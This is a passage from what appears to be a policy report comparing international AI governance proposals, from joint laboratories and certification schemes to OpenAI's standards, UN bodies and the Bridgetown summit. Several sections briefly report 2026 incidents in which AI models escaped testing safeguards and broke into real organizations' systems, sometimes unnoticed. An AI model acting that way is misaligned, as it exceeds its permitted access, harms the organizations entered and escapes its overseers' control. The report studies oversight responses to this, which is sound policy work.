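Some proposals go further by having states develop the most advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded to share equipment too expensive for any one of them. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would move development to a joint laboratory once it passed a "tolerable" level of risk, which they define in words rather than in FLOP.

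A joint laboratory would end the race at the frontier, because companies could no longer compete there. It would also simplify inspection, because any large training run outside the laboratory would break the treaty and inspectors would not have to judge whether it was safe. States without leading AI companies might join to share the results.

CERN has no such monopoly, and other countries are free to build particle accelerators. Ho and colleagues used it as a model only for their more modest AI Safety Project. They warned that even this joint research effort might struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. A closer precedent for an exclusive laboratory is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War to control dangerous nuclear activities but which was never created.

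The main objection is that a monopoly concentrates power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has presented wide access to AI as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He was not discussing a joint laboratory, but his argument applies directly to one. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute.

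There is also the technical objection that an international laboratory would not know how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human intentions, because, as Scher and colleagues argue, nobody yet does. But the laboratory could wait for better methods, whereas a company in a race may lose its position by waiting. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest that a globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for eventually lifting the ban they propose.

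### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and difficult to produce, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Advocates reply that inspectors should track the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced ones, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. Very large data centers are also hard to hide because of their size and power use.

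This reply works for the training of new frontier models. It does less about existing models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those released openly. In August 2025 they thought this was tolerable because existing models did not seem able to do research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now harder to defend. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios, and in September Lehane wrote that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. The MIRI plan warned that once existing models become dangerous to run, a treaty has to control their use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive inspection.

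Another difference is that governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build most frontier AI. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already watch private businesses closely. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These examples show that constant inspection of private companies is legally and practically possible. The draft would also let owners keep their chips and use them remotely. The examples are weaker evidence on secrecy, because an AI developer's code and data are among its most valuable assets and the inspectors would come from rival countries. The draft forbids inspectors to take data out of a facility, but they could still remember what they saw.

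AI is also useful almost everywhere, which makes it difficult to decide what an agency should leave alone. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that billions of people already used it every day, unlike nuclear technology. Advocates reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, also protects peaceful uses. MIRI's draft would likewise let people keep using existing models and let researchers develop specialized ones for uses such as medical diagnosis. But Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so those costs could create much stronger opposition than limits on weapons did.

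The nuclear treaties have also not stopped every state that wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty could not fail even once. To prevent a state from following North Korea's example, they would require any state that withdraws to give up or disable its large groups of chips during a 12-month notice period, though a state determined to leave might refuse. They acknowledge that earlier treaties show such measures are politically and practically feasible, but not that they would work for AI.

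### What the designs say about liability

None of the four designs specifies who would compensate a person injured by an AI system. MIRI's draft has a dispute procedure, but only for disputes between states about compliance with the treaty. It discusses paying the owners of chips that governments buy or take over, but not compensating victims. The conditional treaty and OpenAI's June essay have no liability terms.

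The patient in Tran's chatbot example would therefore gain little directly. The chatbot company might have adapted an older model trained with too little compute to come under any treaty. If the model were covered, the agency's tests and inspection reports could help show whether the developer had been careless. But under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to protect sensitive information and give the Executive Council only what is relevant to the treaty, so a court might never see those records. A developer could also cite the agency's approval as evidence that it took reasonable care.

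With a joint laboratory, everyone would know who had developed a frontier model, but victims could find it harder to get compensation. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so the treaty creating the laboratory would need to specify where victims could bring claims and who would pay them.

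## Shared standards enforced by national regulators

Under a less intrusive group of proposals, an international body would write minimum standards and each country would enforce them on its own companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version. Twelve people wrote it, including two Microsoft employees. Several related proposals that OpenAI made in 2026 keep the shared standards but drop most of the penalties for ignoring them.

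### How jurisdictional certification would work

Under jurisdictional certification, a new International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit national regulators, much as the bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime already do. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for purposes such as war and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected agreement on military AI to take much longer and did not want it to delay rules for civilian AI.

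The scheme has five steps:

1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries build similar agencies.
2. A group of like-minded states creates the IAIO, which works with those regulators to write minimum standards for AI companies, data centers and the regulators themselves.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law.
4. The IAIO audits each country. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
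5. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the fifth step a condition of certification, so that a country could get a certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement normally takes effort and money, and each government would rather leave that to others. If every member's law already contained the restrictions, punishment would happen by default. A government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

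The content of the standards is still open, but Trager and colleagues sketch a version based on licenses. A developer would need a license for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Before training began, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, the training method and the chips, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. Companies that train large models would also need a license, as would data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would now cover models well below the frontier, though the proposal allows for adjusting it.

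Countries would have to change their rules substantially to meet a common standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Most of the others use a written description, so the same model could be covered in one jurisdiction but not another.

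The scheme goes further on liability than the designs for a treaty agency. Trager and colleagues want regulators to harmonize their liability rules and legislators to penalize companies that break the standards for releasing models. The scheme does not specify which company should pay an injured person or which country's court should hear the claim.

### Why a country would join

Suppose a country's companies earn $1 billion a year in profit from selling AI products abroad, and a new regulator and stricter rules would cost the country $300 million a year. Without a certificate, its companies lose their sales to member countries. Joining then pays if more than 30 percent of the export profits come from sales to members. If members also withhold chips from outsiders, joining pays at a lower percentage.

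A country's decision to join therefore depends on who has already joined. Exporters can ignore the scheme if its first members are small markets, but few can if those members include the United States and the EU. Each new member then makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few important markets left, others could drop the mandatory trade restrictions, and the agreement might not survive.

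A country without an AI industry has no such exports to protect, but it needs chips and models from abroad. It may also be unable to afford a regulator with the necessary expertise. The IAIO could inspect companies on its behalf, leaving the country to impose any penalties. The larger cost might come from the import rules, because local businesses that relied on cheap models from a large country outside the scheme would have to replace them.

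Trade pressure is weakest against the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Both have large home markets, and other states could hardly cut the United States off from chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. The two countries would need other reasons to join, such as protection from accidents that begin abroad. Trager and colleagues add that inspection by each country's own regulators would protect its companies' secrets better than international inspection would.

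The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, would also have to change its own rules first. Its federal testing is voluntary, so it would fail the audit if certification required licenses.

Even willing members would find the import rules hard to enforce. A customs officer can check where an aircraft comes from but cannot see which model is running inside a medical device. Anyone can also download an openly released model. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would need to develop further to cover software. Importers would probably have to rely on their suppliers' records, which a dishonest supplier could falsify.

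### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

Sam Altman's proposal would reward compliance with access to AI instead of punishing noncompliance with a trade penalty. On July 1 he called in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyze AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules." SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman wrote that the forum could also guard against the commercial pressures that lead companies to race unsafely.

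Access to frontier models would be valuable to a country that cannot build them, but less so if similar models are available elsewhere. In September Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach today's frontier. A country satisfied with those models would have little reason to accept the forum's rules in exchange for access.

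The reward also depends on the US government, which can stop a company from sharing its technology with countries that follow the rules, even if the company has promised to. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, SiliconANGLE reported.

Two weeks after Altman's article, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) explained how OpenAI expected to reach an international framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants other states to copy their main elements: published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. Congress would then turn these into a national standard, which would be the basis for an international one. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already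 asked for a federal framework with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main federal institution for frontier safety. CAISI is the American counterpart of the AI safety institutes.

The company gave more detail about the international part on September 21, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It called on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through CAISI, national industry bodies and the existing AI safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

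- How to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors, and how much research inside a company is already automated.
- Which automated research should trigger an immediate review by people.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The third would have helped in the summer of 2026, when four companies and a government institute disclosed similar incidents at different times and in different forms. Regulators could have compared the incidents on a common scale. But a standard speeds up disclosure only if it is binding, and OpenAI wrote that its standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models." Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

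OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn general standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use to check a model, data center or application. National institutions could then accept one another's evidence without repeating every test.

| OpenAI proposal | What would be binding | What would remain voluntary |
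|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, June | A US federal framework for frontier developers | Cooperation between countries |
| Altman's forum, July | Rules for participants, as the price of access to the technology | Whether to take part |
| Lehane's essay, September 9 | US law on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting | Industry standards until Congress acts; compatible rules in other countries |
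| Standards proposal, September 21 | Nothing, until a government puts a standard into its law | Adoption by governments |
| Appia Foundation | Nothing by itself | Use of its criteria |

OpenAI does want binding rules in the United States. In the September essay, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements and said that companies should have to notify any organization whose systems their models break into during development or testing. But the only pressure these documents would put on countries is the loss of access to technology under Altman's forum. The September 21 proposal has no penalty for a country that ignores the standards, while Trager and colleagues would impose one.

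That difference matters more as the standards become more demanding. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies can adopt a common way to report incidents with little effect on their competitive position, but a developer that ignores a limit on capability could overtake every developer that complies.

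### The network of national institutes

The institutes that OpenAI wants to build on already work together. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of testing. The UK took over as the network's coordinator.

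The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. OpenAI's list of institutes also includes Germany and India, and neither list includes China.

Members have run joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries can examine a model in the same way. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a February 2025 test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. An institute that tested only in English could approve a model that was less safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise with six other members, which did not include the United States.

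The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a second exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to build better, shared ways of testing agents.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. A computer scores these repeatable tests, often using another language model. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is meant to help outside evaluators and organizations that assess models for governments and businesses. It does not require developers to submit models for testing. After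 the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that members agreed on the need to test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but that best practice for doing so was not yet settled. The incidents of 2026 involved AI systems that combine a model with such tools and software.

### Speed, expertise and the lack of a treaty

Supporters expect this approach to be faster than a treaty. The IAIO would need no special legal powers, because national trade and safety laws would give its standards force. Trager and colleagues pointed out that states and private groups have created other standard-setting bodies without a treaty. They recommended that governments use a summit to start the process and agree on the organization's structure within six months.

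*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, an earlier proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, avoided a treaty for a similar reason. It cited the difficulty of ratifying treaties and skepticism about international institutions. The proposed forum would agree on rules that national regulators could adopt independently, and members would review one another's regulators. Investors might then avoid countries with poor reviews.

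Events since 2023 give little support to the argument about speed. Governments have held several AI summits but have not created the IAIO. The network started quickly and without a treaty, but took about two years to produce guidance on one kind of test. Avoiding ratification saves time only if governments already agree on what they want.

The argument about expertise is stronger, because a national regulator in regular contact with a company can respond to a problem sooner than an international council can. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested OpenAI's models and safeguards, and OpenAI says this work led to improvements in its systems. With separate national regulators, fewer foreigners also see a company's methods. Trager and colleagues warn that some secrets could still leak through the standards, since writing a good test may require knowledge of how the newest models work.

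### Standards written by the companies they bind

A few companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write the standards. Trager and colleagues say that any new body would have to draw on that knowledge, and they call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern." OpenAI, for example, helped found Appia, which will write criteria for assessing companies like OpenAI. Even a company acting in good faith may prefer tests that its models already pass.

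One reply is to give other groups enough votes to block the companies. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. SCSP would give large AI companies a third of the votes and states two-thirds, and governments would pay most of the budget. OpenAI wants independent experts, academics and developers of both open and closed models to be consulted, and says the standards should not favor particular companies, countries or business models. Consultation is a weaker safeguard than a vote, because whoever writes the standard can ignore the advice.

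Another reply is that government institutes can develop tests themselves, as the network's members do. This works as long as the institutes can hire people who understand frontier models and can get access to the models. It also gives companies less influence over the tests than they have in an industry body.

Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued in July that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the companies' offer to help write standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE. Enforcement would stop companies from ignoring the standards they helped write, though they could still write weak ones.

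### Countries left outside

The trade restrictions would harm people in uncertified countries who had no say in their government's decision. A hospital could lose access to chips or diagnostic software because the national regulator had failed an audit. Certification also applies to whole countries, so a developer in an uncertified country could not qualify on its own, however good its safety record.

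Trager and colleagues reply that developing countries could join cheaply by using the IAIO's inspectors, and that the IAIO or a separate organization should share safe AI technology widely. They also want states without frontier companies to have seats on the board. These measures would help countries that want to comply but lack the means, but not countries that object to the standards or that members exclude for political reasons in the name of safety. The trade restrictions would have to comply with international trade law, which would give excluded countries a way to challenge them.

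This objection applies to Altman's forum because countries that stayed out would not receive the technology. Most of it does not apply to OpenAI's September 21 proposal, which penalizes nobody.

### Whether China would accept American leadership

OpenAI published its September proposal the week Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Some coverage, including *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), raised the question of whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards.

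American officials and OpenAI have given China reasons to distrust shared standards. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in July that the international approach should be "built on democratic values" and linked it to keeping the United States ahead. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every government promotes its own interests in international bodies, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the standards would serve American companies first.

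China accepts international minimum standards in other fields. Its aviation law recognizes foreign pilots' licenses if they meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency, but no single rival of China leads that agency. Trager and colleagues think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or nuclear power, although all of them want to prevent a global catastrophe and keep smaller groups from acquiring dangerous capabilities. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, which would guarantee China a seat. In May, OpenAI supported Chinese membership of a US-led body.

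The alternative is to begin without China and hope that it joins later. This would be a minor problem for the voluntary standards in OpenAI's September proposal, and Chinese developers could use a good test whoever wrote it. It would be a major problem for jurisdictional certification, because members would have to keep out every product that contained Chinese AI, and many countries might prefer to stay outside the scheme with China. SCSP wanted China in its forum partly to prevent it from gathering other states around rival rules, and China is already promoting its own AI organization.

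## Organizations open to every state: the UN proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN and China have promoted institutions meant to include all countries from the start, even those with no AI industry. A treaty agency or a certification scheme, by contrast, could begin with a few powerful states and pressure the rest to follow. The bodies the UN has created so far can advise and convene governments, but they cannot give orders to AI companies.

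### The case for including everyone

AI companies train their most capable models in a handful of countries, but the harm can occur anywhere. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made this argument before the November summit in Barbados and said many countries are unprepared. He cited a World Bank report that counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered in 2026 did not notice the intrusions, and a bank in a country without an incident response team would be even less likely to notice one.

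Another argument is about consent. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres complained that AI amounts to an unplanned experiment on whole societies that never agreed to it. Most governments have had little chance to object. In 2024, a group of UN advisers found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the countries that took part in the UN's own meeting in July 2026 had never joined any discussion on AI before.

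Wider participation could also produce better safety tests. A November brief from the UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local testers are more likely than an institute in London or San Francisco to find these failures. The network of AI safety institutes has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America or the Caribbean.

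Small states want the ability to use and regulate AI as well as a seat in the organizations that govern it. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, asked for a role from the outset and warned that access to AI means little to a country that cannot use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems. She was speaking at the Barbados summit, which drew more than 250 representatives, according to a Chinese-language report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

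These arguments show that every country has a stake in how companies develop AI, but not that a body open to every country could control that development. If the United States and China stayed out, the other members could agree on good rules and still have no authority over most frontier developers. Wide membership is more useful to the countries that use AI, since they can share tests, warnings and trained staff without American or Chinese permission.

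### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, one for scientists and one for governments. The mandate came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members had adopted a year earlier.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI and publishes a summary report each year. The report has to be useful to policymakers without telling them which policy to choose. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist,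 and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

By December 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and the brief on building countries' capacity. Guterres presented the report with both co-chairs on July 1 and called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). According to a United Nations timeline, the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage with or without misuse, and that AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

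The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting at which governments discuss AI policy with one another and with companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Speakers could argue for regulation but could not adopt any. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, argued that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of their safety standards, according to UN News (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

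Neither body can set a binding standard, inspect a data center, punish a company or hear a victim's claim. The panel also has no right to demand evidence. It could not have discovered the intrusions of 2026 before the developers disclosed them, because the records were on the companies' computers. A health ministry can learn from the panel's reports that medical chatbots are unreliable in certain languages, but not whether a particular company hid a bad test result.

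### How the panel compares with the climate panel

The usual model for a scientific body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Governments then meet to approve the summary line by line.

| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
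| Members | 195 governments, which nominate scientists as authors | 40 individual experts |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel itself |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to nine years, with special reports in between | Every year |
| Evidence | Published research, much of it based on public measurements | Published research; companies hold much of the important data |

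Line-by-line approval is slow, but governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence in treaty negotiations once they have accepted it. The AI panel gave up this advantage for speed. That was probably the right choice, since an assessment that took six years would describe models no longer in use. But governments can dismiss the panel's findings more easily, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members.

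The difference in evidence is harder to fix. AI developers can keep their test results and incident logs secret, whereas oil companies cannot hide the temperature of the atmosphere, and the weather stations and satellites that measure it belong mostly to public agencies, which share their data. Ho and colleagues worried in 2023 that an expert commission would find too little research to review. A panel could now find plenty of published research but still lack the most relevant facts.

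The IPCC has had limited influence on policy. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later, but emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. Agreeing on the evidence made it easier for states to negotiate but did not make them willing to bear the costs of cutting emissions. The same could happen with AI, where a few rich companies and the two most powerful states would bear the costs of restraint.

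The climate panel has also influenced the courts, although it has no legal role. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda. The judges relied on IPCC findings about how much rich countries needed to cut. A court hearing an AI case could similarly use the UN panel's reports as evidence that a careful developer should have known about a risk. This would reduce liability uncertainty about the standard of care, but it would not help Tran's patient show which company introduced the dangerous advice.

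### What the UN's advisers said about an agency

The advisers who counted the 118 excluded countries also considered a full UN agency for AI, but did not recommend one in their final report in September 2024. They proposed the panel and the Dialogue, along with a fund, shared work on standards, training for officials and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They thought states might later need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

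The advisers' report sets no test for when that point has come. A supporter of an agency can argue that it came in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems. A skeptic can answer that these intrusions did limited damage and that the companies fixed the fault in their testing. Their disagreement would be about how much harm should happen before states act.

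### The call led by Finland and Norway

The leaders of Finland and Norway took the supporters' side in September 2026, at least in part. Their statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, refers to AI systems that had recently escaped testing safeguards and entered real systems. It has three requests, each addressed to a different group:

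- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

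Some press coverage made the statement sound stronger than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a call for binding international government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the statement. The request to companies does use the word "mandatory", but the signatories do not specify who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that refused. An institution able to "enable verification" might employ inspectors, or it might only help national regulators compare their results.

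Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the official text of September 21. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) put the number of countries at 21 the next day. The signatories are more varied than the members of a typical Western initiative. They include Germany, Canada and Australia, but also Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. This range makes the call some evidence of what middle-sized powers want, but it gives them no leverage over the leading developers, most of which are in the United States and China.

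The statement does not mention compensation. Shared incident reports could still help victims if courts had access to them. But companies report more openly when they know their reports will stay confidential, so states designing such a system would have to choose between learning more about failures and giving claimants more evidence.

### Singapore's framework convention and how it would work

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider every option, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards." He presented no draft. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and he suggested that AI might need an institution to set common technical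 standards, as telecommunications and nuclear technology have. Garekar reported that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common legal framework in his speech.

A framework convention lets states start with what they can agree on. They usually begin by negotiating a short treaty that sets a goal, defines the main terms, requires members to report on what they are doing, and creates a secretariat and a regular conference. The treaty takes effect once enough states ratify it. The conference then negotiates protocols with detailed duties, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it separately. An AI convention might start with a protocol on reporting incidents, which costs companies little, and leave testing or limits on capability until later.

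The best-known success is the agreement to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added them in 1987 and took effect in 1989, and every state has since joined both. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI protocol would need a similar rule because its thresholds would quickly become outdated. Even if negotiators matched the ozone timetable, about four years would pass between the convention and the first binding limits. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about 80-fold in that time.

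Climate negotiators used the same method with a worse result. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. The United States, a party to the convention, signed the protocol but never ratified it. Ozone was an easier problem because only a few companies made the chemicals and they were developing substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell.

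The climate case also shows the method's main weakness. A framework can reach nearly universal membership because joining it commits a state to so little. The United States or China could join an AI convention and take part in every conference without ratifying any of the important protocols.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a small test of this approach. The Council, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and signatories from outside Europe include Canada and Japan. The EU signed on the first day and ratified on May 15, 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank. Even one of the convention's most committed supporters therefore took 20 months to ratify a treaty of general principles. The convention requires its members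 to offer remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but national law still determines who pays and what the victim must prove.

The most direct way for any of the UN proposals to help victims would be a global convention with its own liability protocol. Balakrishnan did not suggest one, though he listed insurance, along with traffic lights and seat belts, among the things drivers need when they cross boundaries. Members of the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but two decades later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. A state that exports a risk has little reason to ratify a rule that makes its own companies pay, and the convention works without the protocol.

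### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

In November governments turned to commitments that need no ratification. At a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on November 9, states and AI developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agreed that incident reporting, risk management and verification needed "tangible and immediate results," according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders among its supporters. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market, allAfrica reported. That would give the Paris Call a penalty similar to the trade restrictions Trager and colleagues proposed, but for companies instead of countries.

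The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on November 23, had a broader purpose. Its organizers did not plan to negotiate an agreement and left military AI off the agenda. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne saw the summit as a response to the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

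Guterres wanted a framework within a year and suggested that states start by agreeing on a testing regime, shared safety measures and minimum rules for independent oversight, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. At the close of the summit, he described the immediate step more modestly, as a call to begin discussions.

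The request for independent oversight is hard to reconcile with Gill's assurance that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. An overseer without legal powers can examine only the models that companies choose to show it. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, in which case national regulators with common methods would provide the oversight. The network of AI safety institutes already does something close to this, but with far fewer countries.

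The timetable is also uncertain. When Guterres spoke, UN members had not yet chosen his successor, though he promised to advise that person to take up the issue. The Dialogue in May 2027 falls within his one-year deadline and would be an obvious place to discuss a draft, but finishing a framework by November would be exceptionally fast for the UN.

Delegates were more specific about money and equipment. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, Xinhua reported. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. It would help countries train people and test systems, which might prevent some injuries, but it would not compensate anyone who was injured.

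Mottley came closest to addressing liability. During a public conversation with Guterres, someone asked her whether a frontier company should have to pay for an attack by its AI agent on a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to shut off the company's models in an emergency with a "kill switch". She answered yes to both, according to the UN News account that allAfrica published. The account quotes her explanation only for the kill switch. She wanted every sale to include the buyer's right to stop using the product.

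She says who she thinks should pay, but not on what terms. The company might owe compensation for any damage its agent does, or only if the company was careless. The bank would still need a court with power over a foreign developer and a way to enforce the judgment. A condition of sale would not help much, because the hacked bank may never have bought anything from the company. None of the organizations that developers' models entered in 2026 had agreed to take part in a test.

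A kill switch also has limits. It could cut off a government office or a hospital from a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it could not stop an agent operated from another country or a copy of an open-weight model on a local machine. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little bargaining power over a company that can do without its business. Mottley's demand would be more realistic if many small states made it together, which gives them a practical reason to want a common institution.

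### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offered such states its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

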